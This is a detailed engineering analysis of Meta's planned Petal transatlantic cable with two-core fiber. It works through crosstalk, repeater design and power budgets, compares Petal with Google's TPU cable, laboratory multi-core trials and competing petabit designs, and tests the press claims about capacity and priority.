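Lightwave's *Sumitomo Electric introduces ultra-low loss, multi-core fiber* reports that Sumitomo Electric guarantees crosstalk of -43 dB or less between cores carrying signals in opposite directions. At that limit, the stray light has a twenty-thousandth of the signal's power. If the limit holds for each 70 km stretch, the total after a hundred stretches is at most a two-hundredth of the signal's power. On a path with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, ordinary noise is a tenth of the signal. Crosstalk at the limit would raise that from 0.100 to 0.105 and reduce the path's capacity by about 2%. By this estimate, crosstalk, the problem peculiar to multi-core fiber, reduces capacity less than the slightly higher loss of the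 glass does.

However, the figure comes from fiber wound on a shipping spool, and a cable bends and stretches its fibers differently. Hitoshi Takeshita of NEC makes this point in Lightwave's *Transmission benefits of multicore fiber in submarine cables to be discussed* and adds that even slight variations matter because they accumulate across an ocean. Engineers will therefore have to measure crosstalk again after installation. The instrument maker Anritsu and the fiber maker Fujikura tried four measurement methods on a four-core fiber, and the results agreed to within 1 dB, according to Data Centre & Network News' *Anritsu, Fujikura confirm equivalent core crosstalk results*.

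If the fiber is good enough, its two cores may not need to carry light in opposite directions. *Low-Crosstalk Dual-Core Fibre for Co- and Counterpropagating Trans-Oceanic Transmission* (2025) describes a test in which signals traveled 12,800 km, nearly twice Petal's length, through a two-core fiber with 80 km between amplifiers. Crosstalk was negligible, and the fiber performed equally well whether the cores carried light in the same direction or in opposite ones. For fiber of that quality, Petal's use of opposite directions would be a safety margin. It doesn't reduce capacity, since a cable needs as many eastbound paths as westbound ones.

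### Through a repeater

Each repeater has to separate the beams in a fiber's two cores. A westbound beam arrives in one core and passes through a fan-out, a small optical part, into a single-core fiber, where an erbium amplifier strengthens it. A fan-in then returns the beam to one core of the next two-core fiber. Eastbound light in the other core goes through the same steps in the opposite direction, so the same part serves as the fan-out for one beam and the fan-in for the other.

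Each of the 48 fibers needs one of these parts on each side of the repeater. Each repeater therefore has 96 of them, the same as its number of amplifiers, and the whole route has about 9,600. One design is a bundle of thinned single-core fibers, held side by side so that their cores line up with those of the two-core fiber. The cores are only about 12 micrometers wide, so even a misalignment of one or two micrometers loses light.

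Losses before the amplifier weaken a signal that is already faint, and losses after it waste light that the repeater has just used electricity to produce. In *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-core Fiber Performance for SDM Submarine Systems*, Meseguer, Garuz and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by comparing multi-core fiber with an equivalent single-core setup over distances of 9,230 to 20,512 km. They put the loss of capacity from commercially available parts at no more than 8%.

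Shannon's formula gives an approximate loss of light from that percentage. For a path with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, losing 8% of capacity corresponds to a drop in the ratio to about 8.1, or 0.9 dB. Light passes through two of the parts at each repeater, so each would lose a little under 0.5 dB, about a tenth of the light. This estimate is inferred from the capacity figure, and Petal's parts may lose less. Komatsu and colleagues already used a version they call ultra-low-loss.

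An added fiber loss of 0.7 dB per stretch, a 0.9 dB loss from the fan-in and fan-out, and crosstalk at its guaranteed limit would together reduce a path's capacity by about 15%. A two-core path could therefore deliver 20.8 Tbps if an equivalent path in ordinary fiber could carry 24.5 Tbps. Amitié's fiber pairs are rated at 25 Tbps and Marea reached 28, so Petal could meet its target even under these pessimistic assumptions, provided its amplifiers deliver comparable signal quality.

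NEC could in principle avoid the fan-in and fan-out by using multicore amplifiers. Takeshita's team built one for a four-core fiber and spliced it directly to the cable's fiber, which saved space and reduced the loss of light. For Petal, the companies chose 96 single-core amplifiers in one housing, according to Tom's Hardware to keep the efficiency and reliability of single-core amplification. That priority is sensible because a ship would have to lift the equipment from the seabed to repair it.

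### A power budget for the crossing

Meta claims that Petal can transfer twice the data "without a proportional increase in power or physical infrastructure", which allows for some increase short of doubling. TechRadar makes the stronger claim that Petal needs no added power equipment or physical structures.

Petal saves physical infrastructure because it is one cable with one set of repeater housings and has no more fibers than Anjana. But the number of amplifiers inside the housings doubles from 48 to 96, and the housings need additional fan-in and fan-out parts. More traffic also requires more equipment on shore. At 800 gigabits per second per wavelength, the rate in the Bifrost trial, a fully lit Petal would need 1,250 wavelengths in each direction, compared with 600 for a fully lit Anjana.

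Power on the seabed takes more working out, because the conductor that delivers it also wastes some. *Spectrally and Power Efficient Optical Communication Systems* (2018) assumes a resistance of about 1 ohm per kilometer. The current in long cables is commonly around 1 ampere. With those values and one of the 18-kilovolt supplies that Petal's repeaters can use, an illustrative budget looks like this:

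- The conductor takes 7,000 km × 1 ohm per km × 1 ampere = 7,000 volts.
- The repeaters share the remaining 11,000 volts.
- Each of 100 repeaters gets 110 volts and therefore 110 watts.
- Each of its 96 amplifiers gets about 1.1 watts.

A larger current would not help much. It carries more power per volt but also loses more volts in the conductor. The repeaters receive the most power when they use exactly half the voltage, which gives

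maximum repeater power = V² ÷ 4R

where V is the supply voltage and R the resistance of the whole conductor. For 18,000 volts and 7,000 ohms the maximum is about 11,600 watts, or 116 watts per repeater, at a current of 1.3 amperes. The result is more sensitive to the conductor. At 1 ampere, a resistance of 0.8 ohms per kilometer would leave 124 watts for each repeater, and 1.2 ohms would leave 96.

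*SubOptic 2025 Conference* reports a supply of 8,000 volts for Anjana, which is used here as a comparison. The table assumes that each end supplies 8,000 volts, which is plausible. The figure makes little sense as a total, because at 1 ampere the conductor alone would take about 7,100 volts, leaving about 10 volts for each of the 89 repeaters. The last column shows what Petal would need if its amplifiers used as much power as Anjana's.

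| | Anjana | Petal, 18 kV budget | Petal with Anjana's power per amplifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | 16.0 kW | 18.0 kW | 27.0 kW |
| Lost in the conductor | 7.1 kW | 7.0 kW | 7.0 kW |
| All repeaters | 8.9 kW | 11.0 kW | 20.0 kW |
| Each repeater | 100 W | 110 W | 200 W |
| Each amplifier | 2.1 W | 1.1 W | 2.1 W |

On these assumptions, Meta's claim holds comfortably. Petal would have twice Anjana's capacity and use about 13% more power, while two Anjanas would use 100% more. But the claim is weak, since it would hold even without better amplifiers. Petal would then use only 69% more power than Anjana, because a single conductor would serve all 48 paths.

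Petal saves power by putting all the paths in one cable and by using more efficient repeaters. The two-core fiber itself saves no power, because every core has its own amplifier. A cable with 48 ordinary fiber pairs would need the same 96 amplifiers per repeater and would not need the fan-in and fan-out.

Those repeaters have a demanding efficiency target. SubTel Forum (2023) describes a model cable much like Petal, 7,000 km long with 100 repeaters, in which each amplifier puts out 16.5 dBm, or about 45 milliwatts of light. *Spectrally and Power Efficient Optical Communication Systems* estimates that a tenth of a repeater's power goes to monitoring and other tasks besides amplification. If Petal's amplifiers matched the model's output, they would have to turn about 4% of their electricity into light. Anjana's, with twice the electrical power per amplifier, would need to convert only a little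 over 2%.

Designers could save power at the filter that follows each amplifier. Erbium strengthens some wavelengths more than others, and the filter evens them out by discarding the excess. *Supply-Power-Constrained Cable Capacity Maximization Using Multi-Layer Neural Networks* points out that all subsea systems use these filters and that they waste scarce supply power. The paper therefore evaluates designs by the capacity a path achieves per watt. Sharing pump lasers, as Dunant does, is another way to save power.

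### When one supply fails

In the example, the station in the United States might supply 9,000 volts positive and the one in France 9,000 volts negative, with the voltage close to zero in mid-ocean. If the French supply failed, operators would connect the French end of the conductor to the sea, and the American supply would rise to 18,000 volts. The same current would still flow through every repeater, so traffic would continue.

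Petal can run from one end only if the whole cable needs no more voltage than one supply can deliver. With amplifiers like Anjana's, it would need 27,000 volts at 1 ampere. Supplies at both ends could provide that together, but a single 18,000-volt supply would fall 9,000 volts short. Petal therefore needs low-power repeaters to run from one end, though Meta could have kept its promise about a less than proportional increase without them.

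The same ability helps when something damages the cable's insulation but leaves the fibers intact. Seawater then touches the conductor, and the current from each end returns through the sea at that point instead of crossing the whole ocean. If the damage is close to France, the American supply has to power nearly every repeater, which Petal's is designed to do.

The 18-kilovolt budget includes no reserve, but a real cable needs one. Repairs at sea add cable, which increases resistance, and disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field can create a voltage between the two shores. Reserving 1,000 volts for these effects would reduce each repeater's share from 110 watts to 100. If an anchor cuts through the fibers, no power supply can restore the connection, because light cannot cross the break even when the repeaters on both sides have power.

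## Multi-core fiber before Petal: a Pacific cable and laboratory trials

Google and NEC put two-core fiber on the seabed before Meta announced Petal. The fiber is in the Taiwan-Philippines-US cable (TPU), which NEC built for Google and which entered service on 23 May 2026, according to the FCC. Petal can therefore be a first only in a narrower sense, which depends on how much of TPU uses two-core fiber.

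### The Taiwan-Philippines-US cable

TPU is about 13,470 km long and connects California with Taiwan, the Philippines and Guam. In *Delivering Multi-Core Fiber Technology in Subsea Cables*, Quigley and Cantono (2023) announced the cable's two-core fiber for Google and called it "a first for the submarine cable industry". They expected it to save space in the cable and speed up manufacture, testing and maintenance.

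Google applied for its US licence in May 2023 and planned to start service two years later (Kim, 2023, *Google's TPU Subsea Cable Revealed Amid U.S.-China Tensions*). According to SubTel Forum, the US Department of Commerce later expected TPU by the end of 2025. The cable missed that date by almost five months. The delay is weak evidence of trouble with the fiber, because the FCC took 21 months to grant the licence, which left only three months before Google's original target.

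Tagare (2025), in *Takeaways From Lisbon SubOptic 2025*, reported that NEC already had a working two-core cable in the Pacific. This was probably TPU, because the industry blog post *META's 1 Petabit Cable And The Evolution Of Spatial Division Multiplexing* (2025) calls TPU the only multi-core cable at that time. The post gives its rate as 13 Tbps per core. TPU was still almost a year from entering service when Tagare wrote, but NEC may already have installed and tested part of it.

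Daily Tribune's *Country among biggest gainer from NEC cable bid* (2026) places the two-core fiber on TPU's branches, the side cables that connect Taiwan and the Philippines to the main trunk. The Philippine branch runs about 520 km from Claveria, on the north coast of Luzon, to a junction on the seabed. It has the equivalent of 20 fiber pairs, of which 16 continue along the trunk to California and four go to Taiwan. According to the newspaper, the four Taiwan pairs are the ones with two cores per fiber. Google's announcement does not specify which sections have two-core fiber, and a joint statement by NEC and the Japanese telecommunications company NTT (2024) mentions only that NEC was installing a "long-haul" system of this kind.

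It is somewhat unclear how much multi-core fiber the system uses, because the article first assigns it to the branches in general and then to only four pairs. The published capacities do not resolve this. Daily Tribune gives a total of 260 Tbps for the system, which matches both twenty paths at 13 Tbps and ten pairs of two-core fiber at 26 Tbps.

All of Taiwan lies within about 750 km of Claveria, and the junction is at most 520 km from Claveria, so the junction is at most about 1,270 km from the Taiwanese coast. A reasonably direct route from Claveria to Taiwan through the junction would therefore be shorter than 1,800 km, about a quarter of Petal's length.

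### Which claim survives

TPU was already in service, so Live Science is wrong to describe Petal as the first commercial subsea system with multi-core fiber. UA.News' *Meta plans Petal cable between US and France with 1 Pbit/s capacity* makes the same error.

Meta limits the claim in its news post to multi-core fiber "deployed at transoceanic distances". TPU does not contradict this claim if its two-core fiber is confined to the branches, whereas Petal's multi-core fiber is to run from shore to shore. Calling Petal "the first transoceanic cable with multi-core fiber" would be false, because TPU also crosses an ocean and contains multi-core fiber.

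In their engineering post, Rivera Hartling and colleagues claim the first use "at scale". The phrase has no fixed meaning, but the amount of fiber gives a rough test. Petal needs about 336,000 km of two-core fiber. Four pairs over 1,800 km would take about 14,000 km. If every fiber on both of TPU's branches has two cores, with ten pairs on each, the total would be about 36,000 km, roughly a ninth of Petal's. "At scale" therefore describes the difference fairly, though less exactly than the distance does.

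Both versions depend on a newspaper's account of where the fiber is. If ten pairs of two-core fiber ran the full length of TPU, they would total about 270,000 km of fiber, four fifths of the amount in Petal, and Meta would not be first in either sense.

Another multi-core cable could also cross an ocean before 2029. Converge Digest's *NTT unveils 192 core multicore subsea cable system* reports that NTT is developing a 192-core system with four-core fiber and aims for practical use around 2029. That implies 48 fibers, the same number as in Petal, with twice as many cores. TPU took three years from licence application to service, so a cable of this kind would need a buyer and a route very soon to cross an ocean before Petal.

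TPU is evidence that NEC can build and install two-core cable, but weaker evidence that Petal will reach its data rate. Each of Petal's cores has to carry 20.8 Tbps, 60% more than the 13 Tbps reported for TPU. TPU's lower rate may be due to distance rather than a limit of the fiber, since its paths to California are much longer than Petal's and accumulate more noise.

### Why closely packed cores need signal separation

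Laboratories have fitted many more than two cores into a fiber of the standard width, 125 micrometers. *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance* (2025), from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), describes a 19-core fiber used by NICT and Sumitomo Electric. The cores are so close together that light passes readily between them, a design called coupled multi-core fiber. After a long distance, every core carries a mixture of all the signals, and the receiver has to calculate the original ones.

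The method is called multiple-input multiple-output processing, or MIMO, and radio engineers use it to separate signals that arrive at several antennas. A simplified case with two cores shows the principle. Suppose signals *a* and *b* enter separate cores, and the fiber mixes them like this:

output 1 = 0.8*a* + 0.6*b*

output 2 = 0.8*b* − 0.6*a*

The receiver can recover both signals by combining the outputs:

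0.8 × output 1 − 0.6 × output 2 = *a*

0.6 × output 1 + 0.8 × output 2 = *b*

It needs both outputs to recover either signal. It also has to estimate the numbers 0.8 and 0.6 from the incoming light and keep correcting them, because the mixing changes as the fiber warms, cools or moves.

The amount of calculation grows quickly. An ordinary coherent receiver already separates two polarizations, which takes four digital filters, one from each input to each output. A fiber with N coupled cores carries 2N signals, and any of them can leak into any other, so a full separation takes

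(2N)² = 4N²

filters. For 12 cores that is 576, compared with 48 for 12 ordinary receivers. For 19 cores it is 1,444, compared with 76. The work for each core therefore rises in proportion to the number of cores.

The filters also have to cover a longer time if some signals arrive later than others. This is a serious problem in multi-mode fiber, which has one wide core where light travels in several patterns at different speeds. Coupled cores can have nearly identical properties, which keeps the differences in arrival time small. NICT's *World's First Standard Cladding Diameter 19-core Optical Fiber with Record Transmission Capacity* (2023) concludes that 19-core fiber could need much less power for MIMO than multi-mode fiber in transoceanic systems. Unequal losses are harder to correct, because amplifying a weak signal at the receiver also amplifies its noise.

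Two cores can be placed far enough apart to avoid this. Petal's two cores are to carry light in opposite directions, and the receiver can treat the remaining crosstalk as a little extra noise. Each core then works with ordinary terminal equipment, as if it were a separate fiber, and an owner can upgrade one path without changing the others.

This compatibility helps explain why the industry is starting with so few cores. Hasegawa writes in *Multi-Core Fiber for Submarine Optical Communications* (2024) that two-core subsea fiber is becoming the first commercial use of multi-core fiber.

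Four-core fibers can also work without MIMO, but fitting the amplifiers into the repeaters becomes harder. NEC explained in 2022 that an amplifier assembled from single-core units and a fan-in/fan-out takes up more room with every added core. With four-core fibers, each of Petal's repeaters would need 192 amplifiers instead of 96. To save space, NEC combined several functions in one optical device, which made the device 55% smaller and kept its loss to about 0.4 dB.

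### The 19-core and 12-core trials

The 19-core trial carried 1.02 Pbps over 1,808 km through a single fiber. The team sent 180 wavelengths across the C-band and L-band through every core. Each pulse had one of 16 combinations of strength and phase, which represent four bits, and using two polarizations doubled that to eight bits. Receivers captured the output of all 19 cores at once, and a computer separated the signals and applied error correction. It adjusted the amount of correction for each wavelength to maximize the total data rate.

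An earlier 19-core fiber had carried 1.7 Pbps, but only over 63.5 km. The newer fiber lost less light, and the team developed amplification for it. Together, these changes extended the distance 28-fold, though the data rate was two fifths lower.

In 2024, NEC and NTT used fewer cores over a much longer distance, sending signals 7,280 km through a coupled 12-core fiber, slightly farther than Petal's planned route. IEEE ComSoc's *OFC 2024* describes 12 parallel channels as unprecedented at transoceanic distance. NEC wrote the algorithm that separated the 24 signals, two polarizations in each of 12 cores. NTT designed the fiber and its fan-in/fan-out to keep delays and losses as even as possible. The companies showed that the signals could be separated after that distance, but NTT gives no total data rate to compare with Petal's petabit. The companies expect commercial use in the 2030s.

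The table compares these trials with Petal's design and a four-core result from NICT. Each rate is for one fiber, and Petal's includes both directions.

| | Cores in the fiber | Distance | Rate per fiber | Rate per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT, earlier 19-core fiber | 19, coupled | 63.5 km | 1,700 Tbps | 89.5 Tbps |
| NICT, 2025 | 19, coupled | 1,808 km | 1,020 Tbps | 53.7 Tbps |
| NEC and NTT, 2024 | 12, coupled | 7,280 km | – | – |
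| NICT, four-core fiber | 4, uncoupled | 12,345 km | 138 Tbps | 34.5 Tbps |
| Petal, design | 2, uncoupled | 7,000 km | 41.7 Tbps | 20.8 Tbps |

NICT's 19-core trial sent a petabit per second through one fiber, over about a quarter of Petal's distance. Petal is designed to carry a petabit per second each way by dividing the traffic among 48 fibers. Engineers often compare results by multiplying data rate by distance. NICT puts its trial at 1.86 exabit-kilometers per second (an exabit is 1,000 petabits). Each of Petal's fibers would reach about 0.29, less than a sixth as much.

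Part of the gap comes from bandwidth. The 19-core trial used two wavelength bands, and the four-core trial also needed the S-band, which commercial long-distance systems generally aren't equipped to use. Petal will probably use only the C-band. Its rate per core is modest by laboratory standards, and a two-core fiber carried signals 12,800 km in a 2025 test, so there is little doubt that two-core transmission across the Atlantic is physically possible.

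### From a laboratory loop to the seabed

The team had only one 86.1 km piece of 19-core fiber, so it reached 1,808 km by sending light through that piece 21 times. It used a recirculating loop, in which a switch lets in a burst of light and then closes, so that the light keeps going around through the same fiber and amplifiers. Receivers measured the light after the last lap. Each lap took about 0.4 milliseconds, and the whole trip took about 9 milliseconds.

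A loop is a good test of how a signal degrades because amplifier noise, distortion in the glass and leakage between cores build up with each lap, much as they would along a cable. If the data are still readable after 21 laps, that is strong evidence that a chain of 21 similar stretches could carry them.

A real cable would not have 21 identical stretches, however. Technicians have to splice together many lengths of fiber, each with slightly different losses and core positions. In the loop, the signal passes through the same fiber and splices on every lap. This can make the result too good if the fiber is unusually good, or too poor if a single defect degrades the signal on each lap.

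The laboratory equipment also differed from a repeater's. The 19-core team used programmable filters to even out the wavelengths, and joined the fiber to its amplifiers with free-space optics, which send light through open air between components. A repeater has to do the same job in a sealed housing on the seabed, without manual adjustment and, in Petal's case, with roughly a watt of electricity for each amplifier. Both the 19-core and 12-core trials recorded their signals and processed them afterwards, whereas a commercial terminal has to process data as fast as they arrive.

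NEC has tested some of these steps separately, with uncoupled four-core fiber. NEC and the cable maker OCC put Sumitomo Electric's fiber into a standard 17 mm cable and measured it in water. Ocean News' *Completion of first trial of submarine cable with multicore fiber* reports that cabling had no effect on the fiber's optical properties. The cable can withstand a depth of 8,000 m and holds up to 32 fibers, or 128 cores. Takeshita (2022), in *Demonstration of submarine cable system using multicore fiber and multicore amplifier*, found the same with a 15.4 km prototype and then used it in a loop test over 5,350 km, with signals processed in real time rather than offline.

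Those results apply reasonably well to Petal, since two cores are easier to keep apart than four, but less so to repairs at sea. To mend a broken cable, a ship normally inserts a spare section with a joint at each end. On Petal that would mean 96 fiber splices, half as many as on a conventional cable with 48 fiber pairs. But the crew would have to rotate each fiber on a moving ship until both cores lined up, while an ordinary fiber only needs its center aligned. Google expects multi-core fiber to make maintenance faster because there are fewer fibers, and TPU's first repairs will test that.

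NEC has depended on chartered ships, but Daily Tribune reports that it plans to buy its own vessels to lay and maintain cables, as part of an investment of more than 100 billion yen ($629 million) over five years.

Long service is the hardest condition to reproduce in a laboratory. Subsea cables usually have to last about 25 years, while their glass, splices and amplifiers age on the seabed, where they are hard to reach. TPU had been in service for little more than six months by early December 2026. If Petal opens on schedule in 2029, its owners will be able to draw on about three years of experience with two-core fiber on the seabed.

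## PLCN and IOEMA-1: other ways to reach a petabit

Two-core fiber was one of three designs Meta considered for a petabit cable. Pascal Pecci, who later co-wrote the company's engineering post on Petal, described them in a spring 2025 episode of Meta's engineering podcast. To double the half-petabit capacity of the newest Atlantic cable, Meta could use 48 ordinary fiber pairs instead of 24, send a second band of wavelengths through the same 24 pairs, or put two cores in each fiber.

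All three designs need 96 amplifiers in each repeater. A cable with 48 ordinary pairs has 96 fibers with one amplifier each. The other two designs have 48 fibers, and each fiber needs two amplifiers, one per band or one per core. The table lists the other differences between the designs, assuming two joints per repair.

| | 48 ordinary pairs | 24 pairs, C-band and L-band | 24 pairs of two-core fiber |
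|---|---|---|---|
| Fibers in the cable | 96 | 48 | 48 |
| Fiber for 7,000 km | 672,000 km | 336,000 km | 336,000 km |
| Amplifiers per repeater | 96 | 96, of two kinds | 96 |
| Other optical parts per repeater | none | 96 band filters | 96 fan-in/fan-outs |
| Splices per repair | 192 | 96 | 96, with cores to line up |
| Terminal equipment | C-band | C-band and L-band | C-band |

### 48 ordinary fiber pairs

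A cable with 48 ordinary pairs needs no new kind of fiber, has no crosstalk between cores, and loses no light in fan-ins or fan-outs. On the pessimistic estimate of Petal's losses, an ordinary path could carry 24.5 Tbps, compared with 20.8 Tbps for a two-core path, so 48 ordinary pairs would reach almost 1.2 Pbps. The owner could also choose between fiber makers. Hardy reports that both Sumitomo Electric and its American competitor Corning described their fibers as compatible when NEC qualified its 24-pair cable and repeaters.

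The main difficulty is space. Pecci described a tube 2 to 3 mm wide that holds the fibers, each 0.25 mm across with its coating. Steel wires around the tube protect it from water pressure, and layers of copper and polyethylene bring the cable's diameter to 17 mm. In a 3 mm tube, 48 fibers fill about a third of the cross-section, and 96 would fill two thirds. Fibers need some free space because they lose light when something presses on them or bends them tightly.

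To keep the same share of free space, the tube would have to be about 4.2 mm wide. If the other layers stayed the same thickness, the cable would grow to about 18.2 mm across and take up 15% more room. A ship that could hold 7,000 km of the old cable would hold about 6,100 km of the new one. The loss in capacity would be at least that large, because a wider tube also needs stronger wires around it. Thinner coatings would help a good deal, since 96 fibers at 0.2 mm across take up only 28% more space than 48 fibers at 0.25 mm.

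*META's 1 Petabit Cable And The Evolution Of Spatial Division Multiplexing* said in 2025 that 48 pairs would probably make the cable too thick and might need too much power. The power objection is weaker now, because Petal's repeaters are meant to run the same number of amplifiers from existing supplies, but the cable's thickness remains a problem.

Repairs would also take longer, because the crew would have twice as many fibers to splice as on Petal before the cable could go back into service. Andy Palmer-Felgate, the other Meta engineer on the podcast, explained that a repair ship usually begins by cutting the damaged cable with a bladed hook. It then lifts the two ends separately and joins them with a spare section, which has to make up the extra distance to the surface. Most of the deep seabed is 3 to 5 km down.

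The two-band design is the easiest to repair, with 96 ordinary splices. Its owner could probably stock the same spare cable as for an existing 24-pair system, but would need special spare repeaters. A two-core cable needs its own spare fiber, and a 48-pair cable may need its own spare cable and joints. Today's repeaters weigh about half a ton, which makes them awkward to lift, and Palmer-Felgate said planners try to keep them out of the deepest water for that reason.

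### The second band and PLCN

Meta already had experience with the second band from the Pacific Light Cable Network (PLCN), in which it invested with Google. PLCN has connected California with Taiwan and the Philippines since 2022. The owners had also planned a connection to Hong Kong but dropped it after US security agencies objected.

PLCN uses both the C-band, at wavelengths from about 1,530 to 1,565 nanometers, and the L-band, which continues to about 1,625. Pecci compared the bands to a rainbow and said today's cables use only half the colors. Ordinary subsea fiber carries both bands with little loss, so using both doesn't require a different fiber.

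Using both the C-band and the L-band requires different repeaters. A filter separates the two bands as the light arrives from each fiber, an amplifier strengthens each band, and a second filter recombines them. Erbium amplifies the L-band less strongly than the C-band, so an L-band amplifier needs a longer piece of erbium fiber and usually more pump power. The filters also lose a little light.

In the fiber between repeaters, shorter wavelengths also pass some of their energy to longer ones, so the C-band weakens and the L-band strengthens. Designers have to adjust the power of both bands together to compensate. The effect grows with the total power in the fiber, so it is weaker in a cable that runs each path at modest power.

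PLCN has six fiber pairs, each rated at 24 Tbps (12 Tbps in each band), for a total of 144 Tbps. A petabit would take 42 such pairs. The modest rate per band is not surprising on a route of well over 10,000 km. On a similar route, Google's newer TPU cable reportedly gets 26 Tbps from a pair of two-core fibers, only 8% more. These are design figures for cables that opened four years apart, so the comparison is rough, but neither method has an obvious advantage in capacity.

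*META's New 1 Petabit Atlantic Cable*, an earlier post on the same industry blog, makes a good case for the L-band. It cites an estimate by SubCom, which built PLCN, that eight pairs using both bands could carry 325 Tbps across the Atlantic. At that rate of 40.6 Tbps per pair, 24 pairs would carry 975 Tbps, almost a petabit. The post adds that telecom companies already use the L-band on land, including Arelion between Atlanta and Ashburn, Virginia, and that most current terminal equipment supports both bands. It concluded that Meta would probably choose this design, because no one had used two-core fiber along a whole ocean route and only NEC was selling it for subsea cables.

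SubCom's estimate may not apply to 24 pairs. With the same power supply, each pair would get only a third as much power as in the eight-pair cable. If the eight-pair cable used all the power available, the signal-to-noise ratio would also fall to about a third. By Shannon's formula, with 4.4 terahertz in each band, the rate per pair would drop from 40.6 to about 21 Tbps, and the whole cable would carry only about 510 Tbps. This is the worst case, since distortion often keeps a cable with few pairs from using all its power. A 24-pair cable would probably carry between 510 and 975 Tbps.

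The post suggests one remedy, landing the cable on an Atlantic island to feed in more power, as on the Nuvem cable. Petal, however, is meant to run on power from one end if necessary. On the 18-kilovolt budget worked out for Petal, each amplifier gets about 1.1 watts, which leaves little spare power for 48 L-band amplifiers that need more than their share.

This may be why Meta chose two-core fiber. Using the L-band would have required 48 less efficient amplifiers, with their extra pump lasers, in every repeater. With two-core fiber, all 96 amplifiers can be familiar C-band ones, and the new parts, the fiber and the fan-in/fan-outs, use no electricity. These parts lose some light, but the estimates for Petal suggest that the cable can tolerate the loss.

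### What the suppliers proposed and what they have sold

At the 2025 SubOptic conference in Lisbon, the three large suppliers each favored a different one of these designs. According to Tagare, NEC promoted multi-core fiber and was developing a four-core version, SubCom promoted combining the C-band and L-band, and Alcatel Submarine Networks (ASN) had a "48-fiber cable solution". Forty-eight fibers would make only 24 pairs, which Anjana already has, so Tagare probably meant 48 pairs. He expected all three companies to end up using multi-core fiber.

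NEC has since won the Petal contract. ASN won a contract for the Intra-Asia Marine Cable between Japan, Malaysia and Singapore, but that cable won't test ASN's proposal. ASN describes a system of up to 16 pairs carrying about 320 Tbps in total, and a petabit would take about three times as many pairs at that rate. Thompson (2026), who reviewed new cables for S&P Global, puts the cable's length at 8,100 km and its opening in 2029. PLCN is still the main evidence for SubCom's approach. It has been working for about four years, much longer than any two-core cable.

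### IOEMA-1 and the advantage of a short route

A shorter cable can reach a petabit more easily. IOEMA-1 is to connect the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom with 24 fiber pairs over about 1,600 km, less than a quarter of Petal's length. TechRadar's *Europe races Meta and Japan to launch first Petabit-class submarine cable* describes IOEMA-1 as "petabit-class" and due in the first quarter of 2029.

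To carry a full petabit, each of IOEMA-1's fiber pairs would need 41.7 Tbps, twice the rate of one of Petal's paths. Most of the difference comes from IOEMA-1's shorter distance. With the same equipment, a 1,600 km path would have about 4.4 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a 7,000 km path because it would pick up less noise. The table uses Shannon's formula with a 4.4 terahertz C-band, starting from the lowest signal-to-noise ratio that would give Petal's rate per path.

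| | Signal-to-noise ratio | Rate per path | Total for 24 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 km, Petal's rate per path | 4.2 | 20.8 Tbps | 500 Tbps |
| 1,600 km, same equipment | 18.2 | 37.5 Tbps | 900 Tbps |
| 1,600 km, full petabit | 25.6 | 41.7 Tbps | 1,000 Tbps |

On this estimate, the shorter distance alone would raise the capacity of 24 ordinary fiber pairs to 900 Tbps. Reaching a petabit would require a further 40% increase in the signal-to-noise ratio, and a short cable can deliver enough power for that. With an 18-kilovolt supply, a current of 1 ampere and a repeater every 70 km, the conductor would use only 1,600 volts, and each of the 23 repeaters would get about 710 watts, compared with 110 watts on Petal.

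Commercial terminals don't reach the theoretical limit, though, and they fall further behind at high ratios. Thompson reports only up to 30 Tbps per pair for Artemis, a planned cable between Crete and the Greek mainland, despite its short length of 280 km. A cable that short may have no repeaters, so the light could arrive much fainter than on IOEMA-1. But if IOEMA-1 also managed 30 Tbps per pair, its total would be 720 Tbps. Adding the L-band would make a petabit fairly easy, since each band would need only 20.8 Tbps per pair and the repeaters would have ample power for both.

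The same effect reduces the capacity of longer cables. Pecci said that 24 pairs would carry about 0.5 Pbps over 7,000 km, but 0.4 Pbps over the 14,500 km sections of Project Waterworth, another Meta cable. The formula alone would give about 0.34 Pbps. Stops in Hawaii or Brazil, where Meta can feed in more power, help explain why Meta expects more.

IOEMA-1's funding and contracts are less clear than its route. The European Union has recognized it as a project of European interest under the Connecting Europe Facility, its fund for cross-border infrastructure, but TechRadar gives no funding amount. The consortium behind the cable, IOEMA 1 Holding, has hired the advisory firm APTelecom to help with market strategy and attracting telecommunications carriers. TechRadar does not report a supplier, a construction contract or an exact capacity.

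The date therefore looks optimistic. Palmer-Felgate said that cable projects typically take three to five years, and TechRadar gives a range of five to seven years from planning to operation. Even a three-year project would have had to start by early 2026 to open on time.

### Is Petal double today's best?

Meta says Petal will double the capacity of "today's most advanced transoceanic cables". The table compares Petal with Anjana and three planned cables, including Fastnet, which would link Maryland to County Cork, Ireland, for Amazon's cloud division, AWS.

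| | Length | Fiber pairs | Design capacity | Due | Petal's capacity compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petal | 7,000 km | 24, two-core | 1,000 Tbps | 2029 | |
| Anjana | 7,121 km | 24 | 480 Tbps | in service | 2.1 times |
| Candle | 8,000 km | 24 | 570 Tbps | 2028 | 1.75 times |
| Fastnet | – | – | over 320 Tbps | 2028 | about 3 times |
| IOEMA-1 | about 1,600 km | 24 | "petabit-class" | early 2029 | about equal, if it reaches 1 Pbps |

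The claim holds for Anjana, the largest of these cables now in service. Mediasat extends the comparison to Aurora, Meta's planned cable to Denmark, which would also have about half of Petal's capacity, at about 497 Tbps.

Petal's planned capacity is only 1.75 times that of Candle, which is due a year earlier. Candle's 570 Tbps is 19% more than Anjana's capacity, from the same number of fiber pairs on a longer cable, although Meta calls their bandwidth "similar". The difference may be because Candle lands in six places between Japan and Singapore, so many signals may travel only part of the route and pick up less noise. Candle does not contradict Meta's claim about Petal, because it is not one of "today's" cables and does not cross an ocean. But when Petal opens, the largest cable already in service may have more than half its capacity.

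Rivera Hartling and colleagues compare Petal with the most advanced subsea cables "at this distance". These need not cross an ocean, so they could include TAM-1, a 7,000 km system between Florida, Central America and the Caribbean. Thompson reports that TAM-1 is designed to carry up to 650 Tbps and is planned to open later in 2026. Petal would carry only 1.5 times as much. But the 7,000 km covers a network with several landings, so TAM-1's longest path may be much shorter. Meta's comparison is fair if "at this distance" refers to how far the signal travels.

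Cooter's headline claim that Petal will have twice the capacity of any other undersea cable "yet built or planned" is false, because Candle and TAM-1 each have more than half of Petal's capacity. The two cables Cooter gives as examples both have less capacity than Anjana, which makes Petal's lead look larger than it is.

### Is Petal the first petabit cable?

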